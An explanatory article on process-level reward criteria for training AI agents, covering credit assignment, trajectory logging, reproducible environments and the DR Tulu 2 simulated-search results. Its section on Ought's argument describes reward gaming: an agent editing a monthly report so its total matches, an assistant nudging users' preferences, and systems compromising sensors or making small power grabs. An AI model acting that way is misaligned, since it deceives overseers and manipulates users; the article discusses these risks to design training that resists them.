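# Process-level reward criteria for training AI agents

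## What it means to reward an agent's steps

Process-level reward criteria are standards for judging the individual steps of an AI agent's work, so that training can reward or penalize each step as well as the final result. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over several turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search or a database query, and reads the output. Its environment consists of the files, websites, databases or simulated users it acts on.

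Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Usually the score is an outcome reward, which depends only on how the attempt ended, such as whether the program passes its tests or the answer matches a reference answer. A process reward is a score for a single step. A step scorer, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, assigns this score by applying a standard called the step criterion.

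### How a score changes a model

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the vocabulary size at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action is called a policy. A language model is already a policy, so training needs no extra decision-making component and only has to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the token probabilities.

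Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the usual family of methods, called policy gradients, to one line:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,\Psi_t\,g_t, \qquad \text{where } g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$ (in practice, the text so far), and $a_t$ is the action the model took. The gradient $g_t$ is the direction of change in the parameters that makes $a_t$ more likely in that situation. The small positive number $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The factor $\Psi_t$ is a number that measures how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely in future if $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Outcome rewards and process rewards differ in where $\Psi_t$ comes from and in whether it can vary from one step to the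 next.

The crudest choice is to set $\Psi_t$ to the total reward of the attempt at every $t$. If success earns 1 and failure 0, failed attempts then have no effect on the updates, which vary widely depending on which attempts happen to be sampled. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the reward the policy would have earned anyway. Suppose an agent tries a task eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares several attempts at the same task in this way, with some rescaling.

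A better baseline takes account of where in the task the agent stands. The state value $V(s)$ is the reward that the current policy can expect from situation $s$ onward; with rewards of 0 and 1 it is simply the chance of success from that point. The advantage of an action is the amount by which it beats the policy's own average there:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Of the possible choices for $\Psi_t$, the exact advantage gives the least noisy updates in theory. But nobody can read it off a trajectory, so trainers have to estimate it, and much of the research on step rewards amounts to rival ways of doing so.

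### A trajectory, written out

The full sequence of one attempt is a trajectory. Write $u$ for the task, and $z_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ for the reasoning, the action and the observation at turn $t$, the observation being whatever the environment sent back. An attempt of $T$ turns is then

$$\tau = (u,\; z_1, a_1, o_1,\; z_2, a_2, o_2,\; \dots,\; z_T, a_T)$$

In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) write the trajectories of data-analysis agents in nearly this form, but they count turns from zero and include the observation in the step. In the narrower usage, a step is only the pair $(z_t, a_t)$, because the environment produces $o_t$ and training can change only the probabilities of what the model writes.

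*SAPO* (2026) describes a format for simulated household tasks in which the agent's response at each step contains reasoning and a command. The environment receives only the command, so a false belief in the reasoning does no damage until a later action depends on it.

The running example is an invented one, the March-orders case, in which a company asks an agent for the average value of completed orders in March.

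| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It needs to know what data exist | Lists the tables | Table names, including one for orders |
| 2 | It should see how the table records orders | Inspects the orders table | A status column, with "cancelled" among its values |
| 3 | It asserts, without looking, that cancelled orders are too few to matter | None | None |
| 4 | It can now compute the figure | Totals and averages all March orders | Figures that include cancelled orders |
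| 5 | Its total ought to agree with the monthly report | Reads the report, then recomputes without cancelled orders | A mismatch, then corrected figures |
| 6 | The corrected average answers the question | Reports it | None; the attempt ends |

The flaw is in step 3, because the agent knew that cancelled orders existed and could have counted them with one query. The query at step 4 then runs without an error but returns a wrong number. Qiu and colleagues call such flaws silent errors, meaning that the logic is wrong but the code interpreter raises no exception. In one of their cases, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometer risk zone on a map, and the program's output confirmed that the image had been saved, but the zone was missing from it.

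The table also shows that cutting a trajectory into steps involves some choice. Step 3 has no action, and step 5 contains two tool calls.

### Turns and tokens

An agent makes decisions at two scales. At the scale of the turn it decides which table to inspect or whether to check a total. At the scale of the token it decides which word or symbol comes next. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, connect the two with a simple identity. If the model's output at turn $t$ consists of the tokens $y_{t,1}, \dots, y_{t,L}$, and $h_t$ is everything that came before the turn, then

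$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(y_{t,i} \mid h_t, y_{t,<i})$$

The probability of a whole turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A turn of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of only about 0.13. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an update that makes a turn more likely is the sum of updates to its tokens. A turn's score can therefore always be divided among its tokens, but the designer must choose whether to give them equal shares.

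Tokens and turns differ as steps because the environment responds only between turns. Within a turn, each new token just extends the text. After a turn, the environment's response may depend on a web page that has changed or a query that times out. Because the environment acts only on complete commands, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places the reward for a turn on its last token and zero on the others, leaving the training algorithm to assign credit to the earlier tokens. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of work on credit assignment, describes the resulting problem as doubly hierarchical, since trainers must identify which turn mattered and then which tokens within it.

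Some evidence favors the turn as the natural unit. Ren and colleagues trained a search agent alongside a critic, a model that predicts the state value after each token, and examined the critic's predictions over 2,048 trajectories with 16,323 turns. In the median trajectory, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in predicted value. The result comes from a single training run, and a critic can be mistaken, but it fits the intuition that an agent's prospects change mostly when it acts and reads the reply, and much less midway through a sentence.

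### What an outcome reward does to step 3

If an automatic checker compares the agent's final figure with the correct one, the March trajectory passes and earns a reward of 1. *TRACE* (2026) notes that such a reward usually becomes available only after the rollout, one complete run of the policy in the environment, has ended. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) explains that under GRPO, every token in the trajectory then shares the same advantage. If two of eight attempts succeeded, each token in all six steps receives +0.75 before rescaling, so training encourages the careless sentence at step 3 as much as the check at step 5 that prevented a wrong answer.

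Without step 5, the opposite error occurs. The agent reports the wrong average, the attempt fails, and steps 1 and 2, which were sensible, receive the same penalty as step 3. Zhang gives a more general example, in which dozens of correct actions after a wrong tool call at turn 3 receive the same penalty as that call.

Outcome rewards can still be right on average. If attempts containing step 3 fail more often than attempts in which the agent counts the cancelled orders, then over enough attempts the pushes against the careless sentence will outweigh the pushes toward it. But this can take many attempts, because a single number carries very little information about any one part of a long trajectory. According to Zhang, agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, compared with about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem.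 In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

The problem is worse on hard tasks. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) observe in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that when most attempts contain an error somewhere, a trainer learns almost nothing from one more failure. Feedback on steps shows how far the work was sound before the first error. The first of the two original motives for process rewards was this finer credit assignment, which means working out more precisely which steps contributed to success or failure.

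Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent's chance of success in the March case fell from 0.5 before step 3 to 0.3 after it, because an agent that has decided not to count usually reports the wrong number. The environment gave no reward at step 3, so the step's advantage is the change in that chance, −0.2. Finer credit, in the form of a step reward of −0.2, would discourage the careless sentence even in an attempt that ended well.

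Even with more attempts, however, training on outcomes does not remove every mistaken step. If an agent always compares its total with the monthly report, step 5 catches the mistake from step 3 every time, so the assumption at step 3 never affects the outcome and training has nothing to penalize. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, gives a small example. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day, and the model must find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers alone wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct answer, 12. Whether such a harmless step counts as bad depends on the step criterion, and researchers do not agree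 on one.

### Ought's argument for supervising process

The other original motive is safety. Ought, a research organization then building an AI research assistant called Elicit, explained it in an April 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*.

Ought described a range of designs for machine learning with two extremes. At the process-based extreme, developers split the work into subtasks that people understand and supervise each piece of reasoning directly. At the outcome-based extreme, they train the whole system end to end to score well on some measure of the final result. Ought expected most systems to fall in between, and used question answering as an example. An outcome-based system for this task is a single neural network trained to turn questions into answers. A process-based system chains separate networks that write search queries, pick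 out relevant passages, and condense them, each trained for its own job on human demonstrations or feedback. A system in the middle uses the same chain but learns to write queries based on whether the final answers are rated highly.

Ought's first argument is about tasks whose outcomes nobody can check in time, such as forecasts over decades, policy decisions and theoretical research. Outcome data for these tasks is expensive or impossible to get. But people trust some results without seeing them tested. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood and its modules were familiar. If people can break a long task into short pieces that make sense separately, they can supervise the pieces.

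The second argument is that outcome measures can be gamed. Any outcome measure is a proxy that cannot fully separate what is good from what only seems good. More capable systems optimize the measure harder, and Ought expects that they will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easier way to raise it. Suppose the checker in the March case rewarded the agent whenever its total agreed with the monthly report, and the agent could edit the report. The agent could then earn the outcome reward by editing the report, but a scorer who judged "change the report to match my total" as a step would have no reason to reward it.

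Uesato and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an assistant that serves the same users repeatedly. If training optimizes total satisfaction, the assistant can earn more reward by nudging users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training no longer selects for nudging, though it remains possible. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah have since presented a training method based on a similar idea, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

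This protection depends on how the scorer arrives at the score. The −0.2 for step 3 was based on the agent's chance of later success, so it gives finer credit for the same outcome measure. If that measure can be gamed, a step that helps to game it will also score well, so step scores can give finer credit without protecting against gaming. Uesato and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a person rating an intermediate step may judge the reasoning itself or rely on its outcome. Lightman and colleagues claim both finer credit and this protection for their version, in which people judge the correctness of each step directly.

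### The case for specifying outcomes instead

Ought conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one metric, and that the components lose their separate meaning in the process. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and later moved to end-to-end ones.

Ivan Vendrov, replying to the essay, argued that the people who maintain a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimize it for the final metric, whatever they had intended. Vendrov also questioned whether complicated process-based systems are easier to understand or make safe. In Vendrov's view, someone who knows which outcome a system was optimized for, and in what environment, can probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. Inputs that break the learned system are probably also easier to generate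 automatically, and so to guard against. Limited human supervision might then do more good if people used it to specify the outcome better. Another reader answered that a system optimized for an outcome on its training data, with no insight into how it achieves that outcome, may misbehave once conditions change.

The budget objection is strong where a good check exists. In the March case, one person can compute the correct average once and use it to grade ten thousand attempts, while judging steps means reading every attempt or building a scorer that can. Uesato and colleagues similarly conclude that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. Their example of a task suited to outcome feedback is computer chip layout, where power consumption and area are easy to measure but judging each design decision would take detailed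 expertise. The objection is much weaker for a thirty-year forecast, because even a carefully specified outcome won't be known in time to train on it.

Vendrov's comparison with hand-written software also fits agents imperfectly. A language model trained with step rewards is still one large network, so it avoids the problem of thousands of interlocking hand-written parts. But it also lacks much of what Ought hoped for, because nobody has assembled it from components whose roles they understand. Steven Byrnes (2023) argues in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* that each printed step is itself the outcome of a hidden process, the thinking that came before it, so calling the arrangement process-based looks to him like "almost a shell game". Uesato and colleagues similarly warn that written reasoning need not represent the computation inside the network.

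Byrnes then defended a narrower version, proposed by Holden Karnofsky, that does not require anyone to see the thinking. An auditor rates a proposed step before it is executed, and the update changes only the thinking that produced that step, so training never reinforces an action for its effects in the world. Byrnes accepts that this would stop training from gradually strengthening small, unnoticed grabs for power, but expects it to greatly reduce capability. Byrnes bases this forecast on assumptions about future AI designs and says they might not hold for language models.

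A scorer can judge only what the agent writes in a step. In the March case, the scorer can criticize step 3 because the agent wrote its assumption down. If the agent had made the same assumption silently and gone straight to the average, the scorer would have had only the query at step 4 to judge, and would have needed to notice a missing filter in code that ran without error.

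## Trajectory logs and environments that can be reset

A scorer that works after an attempt has ended depends on the trajectory log, the stored record of the trajectory. In the March case, it needs the exact text of the query to find the missing filter at step 4, and the earlier output in which "cancelled" appeared as a status to see why the filter mattered. The log can't show what would have happened if the agent had counted the cancelled orders at step 3, because the agent never ran the count. To find out, someone would have to restore the database and the conversation to their state before step 3 and let the agent continue from there.

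### What a log must hold

A trajectory log should contain at least the whole conversation, including the messages the agent receives before it first responds. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents Thinkingbox, a test environment for business tasks. Each attempt starts with two system messages (standing instructions to the agent), the user's request, and descriptions of the tools in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. The second system message contains the full policy for that kind of work. Without it in the log, a scorer could not tell whether an agent that refused a refund had made a mistake or followed a rule.

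The log needs to include the arguments of each tool call, meaning the exact values that the agent passed to the tool. A summary such as "Queried the orders table" doesn't distinguish the faulty query at step 4 from the corrected one at step 5.

The log should keep observations as the agent received them. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, an observation may contain document text, spreadsheet values, the output of a command, a calendar entry or an error. If the log holds only the agent's paraphrase, a scorer cannot distinguish a bad decision from bad information. Xiao, Liu and colleagues, in *BRIDGE*, describe a question about brown tumors for which the search tool returned one passage linking them to hyperparathyroidism and another about unrelated finger lesions. If the agent answers wrongly, the final reward does not identify which passage was useful. Most training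 methods attribute the failure entirely to the agent, even when the search tool never returned the document the agent needed. A step scorer that sees the query but not the results will make the same mistake.

Changes to files and databases need their own record, because a tool's reply may not show what happened. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a hidden setting decides whether an operation took effect, and the agent sees only what the tools return. The benchmark logs every observation and every change of state in order, so the record of a travel task includes the actual bookings and cancellations as well as the requests. To judge a step, the scorer needs both kinds of record and has to know which one the agent could see. After an unclear reply to a booking request, looking up the existing bookings is a good step whether or not the request went through, and booking again without checking is risky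 even if the request failed.

Software versions and random seeds matter when someone tries to reproduce the log. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) names some of its models by dated version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, because a product name alone can refer to different models in different months. It also states the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The model that wrote feedback ran at 0.7 and the judge at 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random draws. If a program generated the March database and nobody kept the seed, the second version may contain no cancelled orders, and step 3 would then do no harm. Even with the seed and a temperature of 0, a hosted model can produce different text on different days, because tiny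 rounding differences in the hardware sometimes change which of two almost equally probable tokens it picks.

### Hidden reasoning and shortened context

Some model providers return a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, or leave the reasoning out entirely. Without the reasoning text, step 3 of the March case disappears from the log. A summary can be more misleading than a gap. A scorer that sees "reviewed the order statuses and computed the average" might reward a check that the agent never made, and it would be grading the summarizer's work. A trainer also cannot use the summary to update the policy, because the policy did not generate that text.

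An empty reasoning field is also ambiguous. *DeepStress* (2026), a stress test for search agents, includes a setting that leaves the reasoning spans empty while the agent still searches and answers in its usual format. The log should record such settings. Otherwise, a scorer might penalize the agent for not explaining itself when its configuration prevented it from doing so.

Shortening the context causes a different problem, because the full history no longer matches what the agent read. Long attempts can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the software around the agent deletes old observations or replaces them with summaries. This can help even before the limit is reached. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) notes that recent methods for managing context can improve an agent's research by reducing the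 amount of text it has to process. But suppose the software had deleted the output of step 2 before step 3. A scorer with the full history would wrongly conclude that the agent had seen the word "cancelled" and ignored it. The agent might still deserve criticism for assuming something it could have checked, but that is a different fault. The safe practice is to store the exact input to each model call alongside the complete history.

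### Tokens and probabilities

Training requires more from a log than judging does. Many current methods compare the probability that the policy now gives to each recorded token with the probability at the time of writing:

$$\rho_{t,i} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t,i} \mid h_t, y_{t,<i})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{t,i} \mid h_t, y_{t,<i})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that produced the rollout. The ratio corrects for changes in the model since the rollout. A token whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2. To compute the ratio, a trainer needs the exact tokens and context, and either the recorded probabilities or a copy of the old model.

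The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, so stored text does not show which tokens the policy generated. The policy might have written "cancelled" as "cancel" followed by "led", while the tokenizer (the program that converts text into tokens) turns the stored word into a single token. The trainer would then adjust the probability of a token that the policy never generated. The same error occurs if the software reads a tool call into a data structure and writes it out again with different spacing. Small errors in the probabilities also multiply across the tokens of a turn. The simplest remedy is to save the token numbers and their probabilities when they are generated and never rebuild them from text.

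The log must also mark which tokens came from the environment. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) explains that Search-R1 and ReSearch, two earlier methods for training search agents, exclude retrieved text from the training update. Without the marks, training would push the model toward reproducing the web pages it had read.

### Log formats in use

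No common format covers all of this, and the formats now in use reflect the purposes for which people built them.

| Format | What it stores well | What a trainer usually has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Role-labeled messages | Instructions, replies, tool calls with arguments | Tokens, probabilities, changes in the environment |
| Tagged text | Reasoning, searches and results in their original order | Settings, changes in the environment |
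| Operation traces | Timing, cost, which component called which | Exact model inputs and tokens, if the tracer did not capture them |
| State logs | Every change to files or records | The agent's reasoning |
| Token records | Everything the update formula needs | A readable version for the scorer |

Thinkingbox uses role-labeled messages, with tool arguments in JSON, a text format for structured data. Its examples for human readers include every user-facing message and every tool argument, but they cut long passages from policies and document searches and mark the cuts. The full records are in separate machine-readable files. A person skimming a transcript won't miss much, but a scorer checking whether the agent obeyed a policy may need a missing passage.

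In tagged text, the whole attempt is one string with markers around each part. One search agent in *DeepStress* stops generating when it writes the marker that closes a search, and the software then inserts the results between another pair of markers. Agents differ in their markers and in the tools they need, and *DeepStress* kept each agent's native format because the agent had learned to work in it. A program that merges logs from several agents therefore needs a separate parser for each, and a missed marker can make a search result look like the agent's own thinking.

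LangSmith, a commercial tracing service, illustrates the third format. In the multi-turn evaluation of research agents, its traces provided the number of tokens, searches, distinct web addresses and sub-agents, along with the time each component took and the cost of each phase. These figures can show that an agent kept searching for something it had already found, but judging whether a particular search was a good idea requires the query and the results. A trace is more useful than a flat list of messages when a lead agent starts several sub-agents at once, because their steps have no single order and the trace can preserve which sub-agent did what and on whose instruction.

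### Cutting a log into steps

Even a complete log has to be divided into steps before the steps can be scored. Usually each turn counts as one step. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) scores whole turns and treats the history of observations and actions as the state. Steps can also be smaller, such as single paragraphs of reasoning, or larger, such as subtasks that span several turns.

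The choice can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose the agent starts the March case with a 0.4 chance of success, and each step's score is again the change in that chance. The values below are invented and keep the earlier score of −0.2 for step 3.

| Cut | Score of each unit |
|---|---|
| By segment | Step 1: +0.05; step 2: +0.05; step 3: −0.20; step 4: 0; step 5: +0.65; step 6: +0.05 |
| By turn | Step 1: +0.05; step 2: +0.05; steps 3 and 4 together: −0.20; reading the report: +0.50; recomputing: +0.15; step 6: +0.05 |
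| By subtask | Exploring the data: +0.10; calculating the average: +0.45; reporting it: +0.05 |

Each row adds up to 0.60, the difference between a 0.4 chance of success and certain success. Dividing the trajectory by segment gives the careless assumption the whole penalty. Dividing it by turn splits the penalty between the assumption and the query, because the agent called no tool between them. Dividing it by subtask puts the assumption inside a calculation that ended well, so training would encourage the assumption.

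When someone judges each step, even the total score depends on how the trajectory is divided. If the scorer marks only step 3 as bad, the six segments average 5/6, or 0.83. The three subtasks average 1 if the scorer accepts the calculation because the agent corrected it, and 0.67 otherwise. If training adds up the scores, an agent can also get a higher total by dividing the same work into more pieces.

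Subtasks are still attractive when the work divides naturally. DecomposeR, the method in *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward*, has a research agent write its plan as a graph of connected parts. It assigns rewards to those parts before training the agent to write the answer. The graph makes the division into subtasks explicit, but the rewards score only the plan, and a good plan can still lead to poor searches.

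*World State Generator* (2026) instead divides tasks by results, so its units are intermediate states that the agent should reach. The tasks take place in small generated worlds, including one where the agent must process invoices for payment. In most of these worlds, a language model reads the program's record and decides only whether a given state holds, regardless of how many turns the agent needed. The drawback is that this judgment ignores how the agent reached the state, including any sentence like the one at step 3.

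### Four levels of reproducibility

What a trainer can do with a trajectory also depends on whether it can be run again, and from where.

| Level | What the trainer keeps | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Readable log | The record | Judging the steps that the agent took |
| Replayable log | Every response, in a form that a program can feed back | Going through the same attempt again, step by step |
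| Restartable environment | The starting point | New attempts at the same task |
| Restorable environment | A copy of the environment at each step | New continuations from the middle |

A person, a language model with a rubric (a written list of criteria), or an already trained process reward model can score an agent's steps from a readable log alone, provided that the log holds what they need. Logs can also be reused for other purposes. For example, the work on self-generated research traces turns old research trajectories, at no extra annotation cost, into long reading exercises in which a model must answer questions from many documents.

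A replayable log lets a program present the attempt to a model one step at a time, with the original tool responses. A trainer can use it to recover probabilities that nobody recorded, or to compare a newer policy's choice at each step with the recorded one. The replay works only as long as the actions match. If the newer policy counts the cancelled orders at step 3, the log doesn't contain a response to that action.

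GRPO needs at least a restartable environment, because it compares several attempts at the same task. In *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents for general computer tasks, each task consists of an instruction and a starting workspace. Each attempt runs in an isolated environment built from that workspace, and the reward depends on the workspace's final state. Without isolation, one attempt could edit files that the next would read, and comparing their rewards would be of little use.

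Restarting tasks from the beginning can also yield step scores, without resetting the environment to a state partway through. Choudhury runs the policy several times on each task, finds the attempts that took the same action in the same situation, and averages their results to score that action. The runs can proceed in parallel, which Choudhury found much simpler than a tree search. But the method needs repeated situations, which are common in the text-based household game that Choudhury used, with at most 30 actions per attempt and commands such as "go to shelf 1". They would be much rarer on the web, where an agent seldom reads the same pages in the same order on two attempts.

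With a restorable environment, the trainer doesn't have to rely on luck. The trainer can return to the point just before or after a step and let the policy continue many times, which is one way to estimate what the step was worth. Restoring the environment is also the only direct way to replace step 3 with a count of cancelled orders and see what follows. This takes a lot of computation. Eight continuations from each of the six steps in the March case make 48 extra partial attempts, and a software repair of 64 turns would need 512.

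A saved copy must contain enough information that continuations from it have the same probabilities as continuations from the original point. This criterion comes from the Markov property in reinforcement learning theory, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the condition that the future depends on the present state and action and not on the full history. The copy therefore needs the agent's exact context and the environment's files and databases. It often also needs running programs, login sessions, the clock, and whatever a simulated user remembers. A copy of the files alone will miss a half-finished calculation in memory.

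Where copying the environment is impractical, a trainer can restart it and repeat the recorded actions up to the point of interest. This works only if the same actions lead to the same place. *State2State* (2026), which trains agents to reach chosen situations in text environments, checks this by replaying each exploratory trajectory three times from the same starting configuration. It keeps as targets only the observations that the replays reach consistently. It relies on observations because the full state is often inaccessible, so two situations that look alike may still have different underlying states.

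### Why the same attempt comes out differently

Training compares the results of the policy's choices, so those choices need to vary between attempts. Variation in the environment makes this comparison less reliable, because a step may then look good or bad for reasons unrelated to the step itself.

Live websites are the most obvious cause, because pages change, search rankings move, and services fail or refuse requests from users who have sent too many. If each live search had a 98% chance (an invented figure) of returning the same results on a second run, a replay of 100 searches would match throughout only about 13% of the time. The multi-turn evaluation of research agents gave every agent identical search settings, with at most five results per query, but the results themselves could still vary. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of 203 research tasks in two languages, uses live services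 for searching and reading pages, and runs each agent three times per task to account for differences between trajectories. Averaging the runs makes the final score steadier, but it doesn't show whether the agent or the web caused a particular bad step.

Simulated users are harder to hold fixed, because a language model usually plays the user and responds to whatever the agent writes. A stored reply no longer works once the agent phrases its question differently. A designer can still fix the model version and the facts the user knows, and let the wording vary.

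If a customer corrects an order thirty seconds into the task, a slow agent sees the correction before acting and a fast one sees it afterwards. *AGIBenchmark* avoids this by triggering corrections and ambiguous replies when the agent makes particular calls, such as its first reading of a document, so they arrive at the same point in the work however fast the computer runs.

Methods for resetting the environment are fairly well understood for software and office tasks. A container packages programs with the libraries and files they need, so that every attempt starts from the same installation, and a snapshot saves the container's state at a chosen moment so that it can be restored. Neither can undo effects outside the container, such as a real email the agent has sent, so the environment needs stand-ins for real services.

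For research tasks, the stand-in is a fixed collection of documents with its own search engine. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), a free sandbox of this kind, found that commercial and open-source research systems kept their performance when they used its search service, even though results from a fixed collection may differ from those of the real web. That test covered finished systems, and training is more sensitive because the policy adapts to whatever the environment rewards. *SearchGym* warns that if the stored documents do not match the training questions, the reward may penalize correct reasoning or favor an invented answer. It therefore generates a network of facts first and writes the documents from it, so every question has an answer in the collection. Similarly, *World State Generator* discards worlds in which a plan would fail for a reason the agent could not repair.

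Security is another reason to avoid training agents on the live web. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents* that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and has built an offline imitation of the internet for them to use.

### DR Tulu 2

DR Tulu 2, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on December 1, 2026, offers the most direct comparison so far between training in a simulated search environment and training on the live web. It is a deep research agent, meaning it searches and reads repeatedly before it answers, and it has only four billion parameters.

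One reason to simulate searches during training is to avoid the fees and rate limits of real ones. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that a single attempt at a research task often involves more than 100 searches, and a training run can generate roughly 10 million. Search fees for the original DR Tulu came to around $5,000 per run. Rate limits also leave processors waiting. At 300 requests per second, 10 million searches take more than nine hours, no matter how many processors the trainer adds.

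*DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes DR-Anything, a system that builds the environments automatically. It starts from a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, which may be names, facts, user queries, or documents that users clicked on.

1. For each seed, a research agent explores the collection and gathers information that the agent in training will not receive.
2. From this information it writes a question and a verifier, the means of grading an answer.
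3. The system simulates queries that an agent working on the question would be likely to issue.
4. It fetches the matching web pages once and adds them to the local collection.

During training, a local search engine answers every query from the stored pages. The team built three such environments, for searching the general web, investigating financial filings, and synthesizing scientific literature. It trained the agent in them one after another, starting from the open model Qwen3.5-4B and using only reinforcement learning, without examples from a stronger model. Because searches incurred no fees, attempts could also be longer, with up to 150 tool calls and a context of 128,000 tokens. Earlier open research agents trained with 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and in some cases as few as 10 calls.

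| | Live web | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for search per rollout | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

The waiting time fell 233-fold and the fees about 260-fold. Both trained agents improved on the untrained model, which scored 27.5% on the live web. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no gap between simulation and reality, meaning that agents trained in simulation match those trained with live search. The simulation-trained agent scored 2.8 points higher, but they base no claim on the difference. In the chart that shows training speed rising with the number of processors, Ai2 calculated the live-web line by assuming a limit of 300 requests per second, rather than measuring it. Simulation's speed advantage would be smaller for a customer with a higher limit.

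In earlier work, agents trained with local search over Wikipedia or large general collections of web pages often did worse than agents trained with live search, and one study reported a gap between simulation and reality. Chen and colleagues found that, with the training questions held fixed, adding the pages that DR-Anything had fetched gave better performance than using a fixed local collection such as Wikipedia. This suggests that performance depends on whether the collection contains the pages an agent would look for.

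On ten research benchmarks, the finished model averages 49.3, compared with 39.6 for the strongest earlier open research agent, and comes within 0.9 points of a general model nearly 100 times its size. These comparisons are weaker evidence about simulation than the table above, because the rival agents also differ in base model, data and training methods.

The verifiers in DR-Anything grade answers, so the result does not show that step scores from a simulated environment are accurate. However, the environments would suit step scoring well because a search leaves the documents unchanged. To return to the middle of an attempt, a trainer needs only the conversation up to that point and the same search engine. With 0.8 seconds of waiting per attempt, it becomes practical to run many continuations from each step, which was too expensive with paid search.

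### What a simulation may leave out

DR-Anything fetches pages for the queries an agent is likely to issue, so a good but unusual query is the most likely to find nothing, even though it might have found the answer at once on the live web. A scorer that judges the step by its results would give it a low score, and so would one that estimates the chance of later success inside the simulation. Over many updates, the policy could learn to search the way the builders expected. Overall accuracy on the live web might barely show this, since ordinary queries are enough to answer most questions.

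A local collection also leaves out failures. Its pages always load and never change, and its search engine never rejects a request, so an agent trained on it has no chance to learn to retry a failed request or check the date on a page. Outages and rate limits make training harder, but the agent will encounter them in use. *AGIBenchmark* suggests a way to keep both realism and control, since its ambiguous replies are part of the task definition and occur at a fixed point. A search environment could include planned outages in the same way.

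Reading tasks are easier to simulate than tasks in which an agent sends messages, moves money or edits shared files. Other people respond to those actions, and a simulation includes only the responses that its designer thought of. If the simulated finance department in the March case never notices an altered monthly report, altering it has no bad consequences in the simulation, and a scorer that relies on consequences will not penalize the step.

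A simulation can also be more useful when it is worse than the original. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that agents trained with a weaker search engine searched more persistently and were more accurate on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one. When the first results are poor, an agent has to try again, and the habit seems to carry over. Some of those extra searches would have been wasted with a better search engine, so whether a repeated search is a good step depends on the environment as well as the agent.

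## What can make a step good

People who train agents call a step good for at least six reasons. It may be correct in itself, raise the chance of success, or be supported by the evidence gathered so far. It may also follow a sound method, obey the instructions and avoid harm, or be something a competent overseer might have approved in advance. In the March case, inspecting the orders table would be a good step by all six criteria. When the criteria conflict, the choice between them determines which habits training strengthens.

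### Six criteria

Correctness is the usual criterion in mathematics, where a line of algebra is right or wrong regardless of who judges it. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring to other subjects, defines a step's reward by whether it is correct, is logical and follows from earlier steps. These requirements can conflict, because a step can follow logically from a false premise and be incorrect.

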